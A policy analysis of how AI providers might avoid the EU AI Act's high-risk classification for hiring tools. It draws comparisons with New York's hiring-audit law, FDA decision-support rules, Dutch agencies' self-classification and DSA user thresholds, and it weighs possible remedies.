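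The most recent judgment, *Diagramm Halbach* of 2 July 2026, concerns blank wristbands for hospital patients. Osborne Clarke's *CJEU judgment redraws the perimeter of EU medical device rules* (2026) describes advertising that cited statistics on medical errors and recommended wristbands for checking that the right patient gets the right drug. The Court held that a medical device needs both a medical purpose, given in the maker's information about its use, and an objective medical function. The wristbands had neither, since they only identified patients, as a name badge would.

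*Patient Wristbands as Medical Devices or Mere Identification Tools* (Heuking, 2026) argues that the second condition also stops manufacturers from escaping the rules by not stating a medical purpose. Osborne Clarke likewise says that a manufacturer cannot take a device out of the rules by removing medical language. But if a product must meet both conditions, one whose manufacturer never states a medical purpose fails the first, however medical the product is. The case was about the opposite situation, a product that sounded more medical than it was.

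The two firms can be right only if courts infer a tool's purpose from its function when the maker's documents are evasive. The judgment offers some support for that, because the Court reads a maker's statements from the recipient's point of view. A recruiter who finds a "suggested reading order" in a hiring tool will understand that the tool has ranked the applicants. But if the maker doesn't mention hiring in the manual, on the website or through its sales staff, a court has much less to interpret.

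*Diagramm Halbach* could weaken the Commission's rule on broad marketing, which dates from May, before the judgment. The Court gave weight only to statements about how customers use the product and discounted general promotional ones. "For every task in your HR department" describes a use, so it should still count. A claim that bad hiring decisions cost employers thousands of euros does not describe a use, so a provider could cite the judgment to have it ignored.

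*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says that much depends on how authorities and courts interpret intended use. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) favours a wide reading, under which providers should ask what deployers will use an agent for and which uses are reasonably foreseeable. This would protect applicants better than relying on the provider's own description. But a court would have difficulty adopting this reading, because the Act treats foreseeable misuse as separate from the intended purpose and the medical-device cases give great weight to the maker's stated purpose.

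### What judges cannot do

A court can read a word in Annex III broadly, but it cannot add a use to a closed list, so it cannot rely on the list's purpose to bring in software that prices car insurance. Legislators gave the Commission the power to add uses, so judges have a good reason to leave such gaps to it.

Courts have more freedom where the gap comes from the Commission's draft guidelines. For instance, the guidelines leave out software that scores a self-employed plumber from her business data, but a court could put it back on the list without stretching the Act's wording, because she is a natural person.

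The guidelines would still carry some weight, although they do not bind the Court. In *Snitem*, the CJEU cited Commission guidelines to confirm a conclusion it had already reached. A provider whose product matches a published Commission example could also appeal to legal certainty, the principle that people must be able to know their obligations in advance. In *Halifax*, the CJEU said this principle applies especially strictly to rules with financial consequences. A company that followed an official example might therefore have to change its classification, but a court would be reluctant to let an authority fine it for its past classification.

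Any ruling will take years. OQ complained about SCHUFA in October 2018, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023. At that pace, a complaint made on the day the Annex III rules start to apply would lead to a judgment in early 2033. A provider could sell a hiring tool for five years before the CJEU ruled on what "preparatory" means, and the national court would still have to apply that ruling to the case.

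The wristband case moved faster, with a judgment within three years of the claim. According to the CJEU's *Diagramm Halbach* (2024), the official notice of the case, the claim dates from September 2023 and the German court referred its questions in June 2024. A German association for fair competition sued a distributor without waiting for a regulator to act. German law allows such claims when a company breaks a rule that governs market conduct. If German courts treat the AI Act's duties as such rules, an association like this one could sue the seller of an uncertified hiring tool in December 2027, and the CJEU might interpret the exemption by late 2030.

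## What happened when firms and agencies classified themselves under similar rules?

Court rulings on Annex III are years away, but organisations already classify themselves under several other rules. Employers in New York City decide whether a law on hiring software covers them, and American software makers decide whether a program for doctors counts as a medical device. Dutch government agencies have sorted their AI systems into the AI Act's own risk classes. Online platforms in the EU count their users to find out whether the strictest platform rules apply.

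### Hiring tools in New York

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which took effect in July 2023, regulates software that employers use to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion. Employers must have an independent auditor test the software every year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.6. The law sets no minimum, but US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 therefore gives rejected applicants evidence they could use in a lawsuit.

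New York City's AI hiring law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under the city's test, a tool is covered if the employer relies only on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The employer judges whether its own use of the tool meets this test.

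Two employers can therefore use the same program and have different duties. Suppose two hotel groups rent the same CV-scoring program. One bases its decisions 40% on the score, 30% on an interview and 30% on references, so the law applies. The other gives the score 30% and the interview and references 35% each, which puts it outside the law. A low score can ruin an applicant's chances at either group, and the second group can set its percentages specifically to avoid the law.

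To find out what employers did in the first autumn, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, trained 155 Cornell University students to search for audits and notices as a determined job applicant would. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its pages on two job sites. Across 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 (about 5%) had published an audit.

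The sample consisted mostly of employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about restaurants or warehouses. The researchers also included employers they already knew had published audits, which may have raised the 5% figure.

### What an employer's silence can mean

The 5% cannot be read as a compliance rate, because the share of employers using a tool within the law's scope is unknown. If one employer in twenty used such a tool, they could all have complied. If half did, nine in ten of those were breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the public cannot tell an employer that breaks the law from one that the law does not cover. They list seven possible explanations for finding nothing, and the employer is in breach in only some of them.

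| Why the students might have found nothing | Is the employer in breach? |
|---|---|
| It uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one but has never heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It uses one and has decided that the law does not cover it | Only if it is wrong |
| It accepts that the law applies and is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit and keeps it private to avoid legal risk | Yes |
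| It has an audit and sends its notices to applicants by email or post | Not for the missing notice |
| It has published the documents where few people would look | Possibly, because the summary has to be conspicuous |

The researchers also emailed the employers. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. They may have had no tool, read the rules honestly, or arranged their hiring process to fall outside them. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York to comply. This was a real change for applicants in New York, but it did not help those in other cities.

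Some employers were plainly confused about the law. Several announced that they did not rely "solely" on automated tools, as if that exempted them, but the law also applies when a tool's output counts more than any other criterion. Another employer published a full bias audit with a long disclaimer saying that, in its opinion, the law did not cover its tool. This is hard to explain as gaming, because the employer did more than it thought the law required.

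The audit results contain better signs of deliberate concealment. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues examined were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many hiring tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a tool within the law's scope and then declined to publish the audit. One employer in New York had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though the employer may simply have stopped using the tool.

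An employer that hides an audit of a covered tool breaks the law, which is different from gaming the law's scope. But in both cases outsiders see no audit on the employer's website, which makes hiding one safer for the employer.

A longer search had similar results. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to November 2024. They collected 116, in 44 reports, and found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. They contrast this with an industry report that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applications. Much of this software may only store applications or play a minor part in decisions, so many of these companies may not have needed an audit. Still, it seems unlikely that only about ten of the 500 let a program's output weigh heavily in hiring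 for New York.

### The state audits the city

The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, later examined the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025 and, according to DLA Piper, concluded in December 2025 that it was "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits.

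Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city took these 32 companies from lists of employers that had already published audits. The potential violations concerned matters such as the quality of the audits and the independence of the auditors. They are therefore evidence that employers who accepted the law often complied with it badly, or that a few of them complied very badly, but not evidence about employers who published nothing.

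The department relied on complaints to find those employers. When state auditors tested the city's helpline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

In its reply, the department said that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. The first statement is a weak defence, because most of the test complaints never reached the department. According to Timko and Schmidt, the department agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It would not investigate why it received so few complaints, or set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. The comptroller's auditors found that the department had the power to investigate on its own initiative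 but rarely used it, although Wright and colleagues had thought that the law gave it no such power.

New York may have become stricter since then. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a department with a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a unit for data-driven investigations. The firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The figures from 2023 to 2025 therefore show how employers behaved when they had little reason to expect an inspection.

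### How much of this applies to Annex III?

Annex III removes the easiest way New York's employers had to avoid their law. The provider classifies a hiring tool by its intended purpose, and the hotel groups could not change that class by adjusting the weight they gave its scores. The Act also denies an exemption to systems that profile people, which include most programs that score applicants. Wright and colleagues recommend a similar approach for New York, with a law that depends on a system's purpose and covers any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer says it uses the output. Their findings therefore probably overstate how easily the provider of a ranking tool could avoid the AI Act's duties.

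The comparison is closer for tools that summarise or highlight applications. To claim an Article 6(3) exemption for such a tool, a provider has to judge how much it contributes to a recruiter's decision, much as New York's employers do. But the EU threshold is lower, so a tool whose output is one of five equally weighted criteria could easily have a material influence under the AI Act even if it falls outside the New York law.

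New York's employers also had an unusual reason to stay silent, because the law required them to publish impact ratios that a court might use against them. An AI Act provider has to check its data for bias but does not have to publish such ratios. However, a provider's decision affects every customer, while a New York employer's affects only its own applicants. If the provider of a popular tool wrongly decides that the Annex III rules don't apply to it, applicants at hundreds of employers may lose protection.

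### Software that advises doctors

American device law also exempts some software, depending on how far a professional relies on it. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains that Congress took certain decision-support programs out of the legal definition of a medical device in December 2016. The maker of a program first decides for itself whether the exclusion applies. If it does, the program needs no FDA review as a device.

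The program must meet four criteria. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), one is that it must not be intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern from a device that records signals. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's records or published treatment guidelines. It must support a health professional, not advise patients directly. Finally, the professional must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the program.

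A program that analyzes X-rays therefore remains a device even if a radiologist checks every result. The image criterion resembles the AI Act's profiling bar in this respect, since an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk.

The American exclusion is narrower than Article 6(3) in that software must meet all four of its criteria, whereas an AI system needs to meet only one of Article 6(3)'s four conditions. It also requires that users be able to check the basis for the software's recommendations. Article 6(3) has no such requirement, so a recruiter may be unable to find out why an exempt tool left a diploma out of a summary. But EU authorities can examine a written assessment and a database entry, while an American maker that relies on the exclusion can start selling without telling the FDA.

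In its 2022 guidance, the FDA treated software that gave a doctor one specific recommendation differently from software that offered several options. This gave makers an incentive to change what appeared on the screen, though it doesn't prove that any did. Suppose a program recommends one antibiotic for a patient with pneumonia. Its maker could display two more drugs below the first and argue that the program now only offered options. A busy doctor would probably still prescribe the drug at the top. If the added drugs were poor choices, the change would make the program slightly more dangerous and less likely to count as a device.

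According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), other critics, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, thought the guidance was too strict. They argued that the FDA had imposed conditions with no clear basis in the statute and was holding back useful software.

On 6 January 2026 the FDA relaxed its position. Under a policy of enforcement discretion, it does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other criteria. Makers of such programs no longer have a reason to display extra drugs that nobody should prescribe. But they now have to judge when only one option is appropriate, and a maker that wants to keep its program simple will be tempted to decide that this is often so.

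Providers could make the same kind of change to a hiring tool. To avoid making a specific recommendation, a provider might replace "invite Ms Novak" with a list of five "possible matches", with Ms Novak at the top. That would probably fail, because choosing the five candidates is still profiling.

The Commission's draft may also follow the same course as the American guidance. Industry has criticised both for going beyond the law they interpret, and the FDA made some concessions within four years, although Congress did not change the four criteria. Providers can therefore gain leeway without a change in the law if a regulator rewrites its examples or decides not to enforce part of the rule.

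### Dutch agencies try the AI Act's classes

In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) asked 70 central-government organisations to list the AI systems they were using or had tried in the past five years, and to estimate each system's class under the AI Act. All 70 replied. The full results are in *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), with an English summary in *Focus on AI in central government* (2024).

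The organisations reported 433 systems, of which 120 were in use and 167 were still experiments. Most of the rest were experiments that had ended.

| Organisation's own estimate | Number of systems | Share of the 287 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | 155 | 54% |
| Limited risk (transparency duties only) | 60 | 21% |
| High risk | 30 | 10% |
| Unknown | 42 | 15% |

The organisations said they had assessed the risks of 132 of the 287 systems, or 46%. They had not done so for 81, and did not know whether they had for the other 74. A third of the systems that they themselves considered high-risk had no risk assessment. Some organisations explained that they had not done one because an experiment was at too early a stage, or because the system used only public information.

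The auditors pointed out that organisations have an incentive not to classify a system as high-risk, because this avoids the Act's strict requirements. Ewout Irrgang of the audit office went further, telling the Dutch broadcaster NOS that "there is a drive not to classify AI systems as risky" (DutchNews, 2024). But the auditors inferred this incentive from the rules. They relied on what the organisations told them and did not check whether any classification was correct, so their figures cannot show that an agency chose a low class on purpose.

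The replies contain much clearer evidence of honest uncertainty. Of three organisations with systems for comparing fingerprints, one called its system minimal-risk, another limited-risk and the third high-risk. The auditors noted that all three could be right, because the class depends on the use. Similar fingerprint comparisons can be used to open an office door or to search for a suspect in a police database.

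Another organisation admitted that it had not yet classified its systems properly. It had provisionally put its simpler AI, and any AI with no effect outside the organisation, in the minimal-risk class, and its advanced image and text processing in the limited-risk class. It expected to change some of these classifications later. They were rough guesses based partly on technical sophistication, which does not determine a system's class under the Act.

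Some agencies seem to have erred on the side of caution. They listed as high-risk a system that transcribes and translates interviews in migration cases for legal translators. An agency trying to avoid that classification could have called this a narrow procedural task. They also listed a system that detects threats to digital security, although Annex III has no obvious entry for it.

Agencies' classifications of the systems they built themselves also count against gaming, though only weakly. Agencies called 17 of their 115 in-house systems high-risk (15%), compared with 13 of the 172 they acquired in other ways (8%). If they were choosing low classes to avoid work, they should have done so most often for in-house systems, because they would have the provider's duties for those. However, in-house systems may simply do more sensitive work.

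Companies selling software may be less candid than these agencies were. When the agencies answered, a high-risk label had no immediate legal consequences and could not lose them customers. They also answered after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. According to DutchNews, algorithms had a central role in identifying potential fraudsters in that scandal, and thousands of people were wrongly accused. Few officials would have wanted to be caught hiding another dangerous system. The audit is therefore better evidence of how confusing the classes are than of what a provider will do when a label costs it money. It also predates the Commission's draft guidelines, which may have removed some of the confusion.

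In answers to questions from the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the Dutch government said that each organisation was responsible for classifying its own systems correctly. It offered them written guidance, a working group, a consultation hour and webinars. It also expected ministries to report on the registration of their high-risk systems in February 2025, according to another page of the Tweede Kamer papers.

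Publication has improved since the audit, when only 22 of the 433 systems were in the government's public algorithm register. According to a 2025 letter to the Tweede Kamer, the register held 1,000 algorithms, up from 675 at the start of the year, and ministries had promised to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of the year. The register also contains algorithms that are not AI, so the 1,000 cannot be compared directly with the 22. A longer register makes it easier to spot when two agencies classify similar systems differently, but an agency that wrongly considers its system low-risk may still leave it out.

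### Telegram, WhatsApp and 45 million users

Self-classification has a better record where companies have to publish a number. The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to "very large" online platforms, those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Platforms count their own users and publish the result, and the European Commission then decides which to designate as very large.

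WhatsApp crossed the threshold of 45 million users by its own count. The count excludes private messages but includes channels, which let news outlets and public figures post to a wide audience, much like a social network. The Star's *WhatsApp faces tougher EU rules as users top 45 million* (2025) reports that WhatsApp's owner, Meta, disclosed an average of 46.8 million monthly users of channels for the second half of 2024. Meta published this figure even though it was only 4% above the threshold and a slightly narrower definition of a "user" might have kept WhatsApp below it.

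The Commission designated WhatsApp a Very Large Online Platform on 26 January 2026 (European Commission, *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform*, 2026). This took about eleven months, but the Commission did not have to prove that Meta had hidden anything. The Commission also enforces the strict rules. Its list of designated platforms records a €550 million fine for the online marketplace AliExpress in July 2026.

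Meta may have reported its user count honestly because designation would add relatively little work. It already ran Facebook and Instagram under the same rules, so it had the staff and procedures for another designated service. A false count would also have been risky, since many employees can see the true one.

Telegram, a messaging app that also has public channels, reported 41 million EU users in the six months to February 2024, about 9% below the threshold, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU in touch with Telegram as it nears criterion* (2024). The Commission said it was in touch with the company. According to heise online's *EU examines stricter classification of Telegram*, which retells a Bloomberg report, unnamed EU officials doubted the number and were discussing with Telegram how to define the platform.

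Telegram's EU headquarters are in Belgium, where the telecoms regulator supervises it as long as it stays below the threshold of 45 million users. In February 2025 the regulator told Euronews (2025) that it considered Telegram unlikely to exceed that number then. The regulator was also waiting for the Commission to adopt rules on how to calculate the average number of users, which might change the published figures. Telegram had therefore been counting its users before the method was fully settled, when a company can choose a low count in good faith or in bad faith.

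A single figure just below a threshold is poor evidence of gaming, because a platform that grows from 30 million users to 60 million has to pass 41 million on the way. Sallee and Slemrod compared the fuel ratings of many cars, and researchers could do something similar with platforms if enough of them reported figures near the 45 million threshold. For Telegram alone, they could check whether the reported number stalls below the threshold while independent measures of its use keep rising.

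The user count has some of the same weaknesses as a provider's statement of intended purpose. Telegram and WhatsApp both mix private messages with public channels, and each company makes the initial decision about which activity to count. But the Digital Services Act gives outsiders much more to check. Telegram had to publish its count even though it was below the threshold, and must update it at least every six months, so regulators can question a figure that looks too low. The provider of a "document assistant" outside Annex III never has to report how many of its customers use it to rank job applicants.

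## What would make the classification harder to game, and at what price?

In 2023 one of the EU's legislators wanted to require providers to notify an authority whenever they claimed that an AI system listed in Annex III was harmless and therefore exempt. Telegram already has a similar duty under the EU's platform rules, because it must publish its user count even while it stays below the threshold for the strictest of them.

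### Telling an authority first

Under the amendments the European Parliament adopted in June 2023, the maker of a CV-summary tool would have had to send its reasoning to a national authority in a "reasoned notification", or to the AI Office if it meant to sell the tool in more than one member state. The authority would have had three months to object, and the provider could have contested an objection. A one-page notification would have been enough, according to Parliament's draft recital, which the Council of the European Union reprinted in its negotiating note of September 2023. The Commission would have supplied a template.

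The provider could have sold the tool the day after notifying, without waiting for an answer. But if it had misclassified the tool and launched before the deadline for objections, it would have faced a fine. Waiting three months would have protected it from that fine. National authorities would also have reported each year how many notifications they received and what they decided. The current database will show how many providers claim an exemption, but not how often officials disagree with them.

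Notification would have made it much harder to stretch the four exemptions unnoticed, because an official would have seen every claim. But only providers who accepted that their system had a listed use would have had to notify, so the requirement would not have affected a provider that called its product a "document assistant" and placed it outside Annex III. Some providers would probably have switched from claiming an exemption to arguing that their system had no listed use.

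The main cost is staff. If 2,000 providers each sent a one-page notification to one national authority, and an official spent a day on each, the work would occupy about nine officials for a year. But most notifications would arrive just before the rules started to apply, and clearing them within three months would take more than thirty officials. In a day, an official could read the page and ask a question or two, but couldn't test the software.

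An overloaded authority would give providers a new way to game the classification. A provider could describe its tool as one that "structures applications for recruiters", wait three months, and treat the lack of a reply as approval. Parliament's draft let authorities intervene later if a system presented a risk, but a provider that had waited would have had a good argument against any penalty. A better version would state that an authority's failure to reply does not settle how the system is classified.

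Negotiators removed the notification duty in the September compromise. In the passage explaining the new text, the Council's presidency says the replacements (a written assessment, registration and random checks) would ensure "traceability and oversight", but does not explain what was wrong with notification. Workload is the most likely reason, though Parliament was also asking for looser exemption criteria at the time and may have traded one for the other.

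### South Korea's two-part test

South Korea has a voluntary form of notification. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires a company to review in advance whether its system is "high-impact" and lets the company ask the science ministry to confirm its conclusion.

The Korean test also differs from the EU's by making harm part of the definition. A system is high-impact if a company uses it in a listed field, such as hiring or loan decisions, and it may significantly affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights. A program that turns CVs into plain text is therefore excluded without its maker having to show that the task is "procedural" or "preparatory". Article 6(3) of the EU Act also excludes such a program, but through four conditions that lawyers can argue over.

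The drawback of the Korean test is that "significantly" is vague. The maker of a summary tool could argue that eighty words about an applicant do not "significantly" affect anyone, and Korean law has nothing like the EU rule that denies the exemption to systems that profile people. Asking the ministry to confirm whether a system is covered helps an honest company that is unsure, but a company that expects an unwelcome answer will not ask. The maximum fine is also low, at 30 million won (less than €20,000), and the government promised at least a year without fines, so there is little evidence yet of how companies behave under the law.

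### Publishing the reasons

The least burdensome remedy would be to restore two items that legislators cut from the public database in 2026: the summary of a provider's reasons for classifying its system as not high-risk, and the list of countries where it sells the system. The consumer organisation BEUC criticised much of the 2026 deal but supported the return of the registry itself, according to IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*.

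Publishing providers' reasons for claiming an exemption would make weak claims easier to challenge. A competitor that had paid to certify its own tool could read why its rival had not, and send the entry to an authority with a few screenshots. Providers would respond by copying wording that had already survived a challenge, and within a year most entries might repeat the same sentences from the Commission's guidelines.

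Fixed questions would be harder to answer with boilerplate. The database entry could include three: does a recruiter see the tool's output before deciding, does the tool leave out anything the applicant sent, and has the provider compared decisions made with and without it? The maker of a summary tool would have to answer yes to the second. Legislators would also have to create a penalty for false entries for this to deter anyone, because the current fine for misleading information covers only replies to an authority's request.

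Some companies will object that such yes-or-no answers reveal trade secrets. That is a fair objection to publishing a model's instructions or weights, but a competitor could learn whether a tool omits part of a CV from a trial subscription.

### Random checks, on and off the register

Authorities may already check exempt systems at random, but the law sets no number. A fixed yearly sample would let them estimate how common misclassification is, which they cannot do from complaints. If an authority drew 150 exempt entries at random and found 30 wrong, it could estimate the error rate at 20%, plus or minus about six percentage points. If each check took one official two weeks, the sample would keep seven officials busy for a year.

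Companies that break the rules could pay part of the cost of enforcement. The 2026 amendment (text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) lets the AI Office recover the full cost of its enforcement work, including staff costs, from an operator in breach. Providers that follow the rules would pay no fee, but they would still spend some days answering questions.

Inspectors might focus on registered tools because the register gives them a list of names. If an authority checked 10% of registered exempt tools a year and 1% of products outside the register, a registered tool would have a 41% chance of being checked over five years, and an unregistered one 5%. A provider with a doubtful claim to exemption would then have a strong reason not to register, so using the database to choose inspections would reduce the number of tools in it. New York's inspectors left a similar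 gap by reviewing employers that had already published audits.

An authority could avoid this by sampling employers. It could pick 200 at random, ask which software they had used to fill their last ten vacancies, and look up how each provider had classified its product. This would cover the "document assistant" and the general chatbot as well as the registered hiring tool. It would burden employers that had done nothing wrong and miss the recruiter who pastes CVs into a private chatbot account and doesn't mention it. Even so, an authority would learn little from the other remedies here about products whose providers say they are not on the list.

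### A general anti-avoidance clause

Tax law has rules for companies that follow its wording but defeat its purpose. The EU's Anti-Tax Avoidance Directive of 2016 requires member states to ignore an arrangement when they calculate a company's tax if a main purpose of the arrangement was to gain a tax advantage, the advantage defeats the purpose of the tax law, and the arrangement lacks valid commercial reasons that reflect economic reality.

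A similar clause in the AI Act could let an authority ignore the way a provider has described, divided or timed its system. It would be useful against the company that sells its housing-benefit program as four tools under four contracts, and the founder who gives his unfinished ranking program to his brother two days before the rules start. The courts' doctrine of abuse might already cover both cases, but it is unclear whether the doctrine applies to duties. A written clause would remove that doubt and could provide for a fine.

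It would not affect personality scores sold to car insurers. The legislators left car insurance off the list, so these sales do not defeat any purpose a court could find in the Act. It also would not help an applicant whose recruiter used a chatbot without anyone having arranged it.

The clause would make honest firms less certain how the law applies to them. A start-up that sells a CV converter and an interview scheduler separately for good reasons could not be sure that an inspector would believe them. A dishonest competitor would prepare a file of commercial reasons for doing the same. Advance rulings would help the start-up but give authorities more work. Officials may also leave the clause unused, as British accounting regulators mostly did with their general standard.

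### Smaller steps

Every remedy discussed so far raises the chance that a provider is caught. Graded duties would instead reduce what a provider gains by leaving the high-risk class. The table uses assumed costs for three hiring tools.

| Tool | Duties in a stepped scheme | Assumed cost |
|---|---|---|
| Converts CVs into text | Written assessment and database entry, as now | €5,000 |
| Summarises or highlights CVs | Also tell applicants, and test each year whether the tool changes shortlists | €35,000 |
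| Ranks applicants | All the present high-risk duties | €100,000 |

Under the current rules, the maker of a summary tool that passes as exempt pays €5,000 instead of €100,000, saving €95,000. Under the stepped scheme, it would save only €30,000 by passing the tool off as a text converter. If the disguise costs €50,000 in lost features and customers, it is profitable only under the current rules. The maker of a ranking tool would still save €65,000 under the stepped scheme by presenting it as a summariser, but it would have to test the tool's effect on shortlists every year, and the test might well reveal that it is a ranking tool.

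The scheme replaces one boundary with two, which would create more room for legal dispute, and legislators would have to decide which duties apply to the middle step. It would also need a definition of "summarise" that product designers couldn't easily get around. I expect that within months a provider would offer a summarising feature under another name, such as "structured extraction", to avoid the definition.

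In 2023, Parliament proposed requiring everyone who developed or used AI, whatever its risk class, to make their "best efforts" to follow six principles, including human oversight, transparency and fairness. But Parliament specified that this would create no new obligations, so the proposal would hardly have changed what a provider saves by leaving the high-risk class.

The legislators already grade some duties, mostly by company size. But in 2023 the Council's presidency gave up the exemption the Council had wanted for micro and small firms from the entries on credit scoring and insurance, reasoning that the effect on people's rights would not depend on company size. The same reasoning favours grading duties by what a tool does to applicants.

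### Judging a system by what it can do

The 2026 amendment bans AI systems that produce intimate images of identifiable people without consent. The ban covers systems intended for that purpose, but also a system marketed as, say, a photo editor if its design or capabilities make such images a foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification, and the provider has no reasonable safeguards to prevent them.

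In hiring, this would close the gap the Commission's draft leaves for a general assistant whose provider consistently excludes recruitment but knows that customers upload CVs anyway. The assistant would be high-risk unless its provider took reasonable steps to stop it from ranking applicants.

The comparison is imperfect because many people have good reasons to ask an assistant about CVs, while hardly anyone has a good reason to want the banned images. A careers adviser may want to compare two versions of a client's CV, and a crude safeguard would block her request. Providers could also install safeguards that look better than they are. For example, an assistant might decline to "rank these applicants" but then list the same people in order of nursing experience.

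### What the Commission can already change

The Act lets the Commission amend the list under Article 7 and change the exemption conditions under Article 6(6) and (7). It also requires the Commission to review the list every year under Article 112.

To add a use under Article 7, the Commission must show that the use falls within one of the eight existing areas and carries at least as much risk as those already listed. Car insurance could probably qualify, since the fifth area covers essential private services. Software that sets an individual price for each shopper probably could not, so adding it would require a new law. The risk comparison is also open to dispute because, as Gasiola and colleagues point out, there is no official method for making it. The Commission adds a use by delegated act, which takes effect only if neither Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, a period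 either can extend to six.

Under Parliament's amendments, the Commission could have added whole areas to Annex III and would have considered a system's general capabilities apart from its intended purpose. National authorities could have asked for a reassessment, and the Commission would have had to publish its reasons. The final Article 7 includes none of this. The Act requires the Commission to consider new areas by August 2028 and every four years after that, but the Commission can only report on them to the legislators.

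The Commission's power to change the exemption conditions also shrank. The September 2023 compromise would simply have let it "update" them, but the final law requires concrete and reliable evidence for every change. In its draft guidelines, the Commission mentions its power to add and modify conditions but not its duty to delete any that weaken protection. That may be an oversight, but a provider might understandably conclude that deletion is unlikely.

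As of early December 2026, the Commission does not seem to have used any of these powers to change the list or the conditions. The 2026 changes came through ordinary legislation. EDRi objects that legislators rushed in the new bans even though Article 112 already provided a process for reviewing prohibited practices.

Those bans do show that the EU can act quickly. The Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records member states' first views on Spain's proposal for one in February 2026, and that ban was law by the end of July. But anyone could see the harm in the images, whereas a job applicant who never hears back from an employer can't tell whether software rejected her. A product outside Annex III also produces no incident reports for a yearly review to draw on.

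A list that the Commission updates after problems appear will therefore lag behind providers in most cases. Suppose a company starts selling personality scores to car insurers in January 2028. If a newspaper exposes the practice a year later, the Commission might take up the case in its next review, adopt a delegated act in 2030, and give providers until 2031 to comply. By then the company would have sold the scores for three years, and it could move on to phone insurers. If it had first sold the product in November 2027, it could also argue that the transitional rule protects the unchanged product from the new entry.

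### Is the class already too wide?

Many companies would say all these remedies address the wrong problem. They would argue that the high-risk class is too broad, and that providers who try to avoid it often make harmless tools that should never have been subject to its duties.

Considerable evidence supports them. The hiring entry covers nearly everything related to recruitment, and the Commission wants the exemptions read narrowly. A tool that warns a company about inconsistent hiring decisions protects applicants, yet it becomes high-risk if it names the recruiters responsible. The legislators conceded in 2026, in a recital published by the Council of the European Union, that delays in standards and national authorities had made the burden of compliance "heavier than expected". BSA, the software trade association, told the Commission in its consultation response that the draft guidelines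 would cover general-purpose systems as a class.

Classification is also hard work. Bertolini et al. compare it to a riddle set by a sphinx in Brussels, and they state the question in a single sentence of about 85 words. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a policy brief, lists both the "practical uncertainty and burden of classification" and the risk of loopholes among the law's obstacles, although these two complaints usually come from opposite camps.

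Uncertainty costs small firms the most relative to their turnover. A €10,000 legal opinion is 0.5% of a year's turnover for a company that earns €2 million, and 0.0002% for one that earns €5 billion. Measuring risk costs small firms even more. Gasiola and colleagues recommend that providers estimate the probability of harm under several definitions, so that they cannot pick the most flattering one. But they warn that this can mean examining huge logs and tracing harms far downstream, which small and medium-sized companies would struggle to afford. A small firm may respond by dropping a useful feature or leaving the market to a competitor with a legal department.

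Wider exemptions might reduce gaming. If the Commission clearly exempted every tool that copies CV facts under fixed headings, hundreds of honest providers could stop paying for legal opinions, and inspectors could concentrate on software that scores people. Companies also have less excuse for working around a rule that most of them consider reasonable.

But exempting all summaries would still leave a boundary to game. Makers of ranking tools would have a strong reason to turn their rankings into summaries, and the tools just outside the high-risk class would be more dangerous than the ones there now. Early, specific guidance is a better response to uncertainty. Denmark asked in February for guidance at least six months before the high-risk rules apply. If the Commission adopts its guidelines by the end of 2026, providers will have them eleven months before the rules apply.

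Whether stricter checks are worth the cost depends mostly on how many exemptions are wrong. Suppose the providers of 1,000 exempt tools each spend €2,000 on a prior notification, €2 million in all, and the authority catches half of the errors. If 200 of the tools are misclassified, each correction costs providers €20,000, which is cheap for a tool that screens thousands of applicants. If only ten are misclassified, each correction costs €400,000, and industry has the stronger argument. Nobody knows yet which figure is closer, but checking a random sample of 150 entries would largely settle the question.
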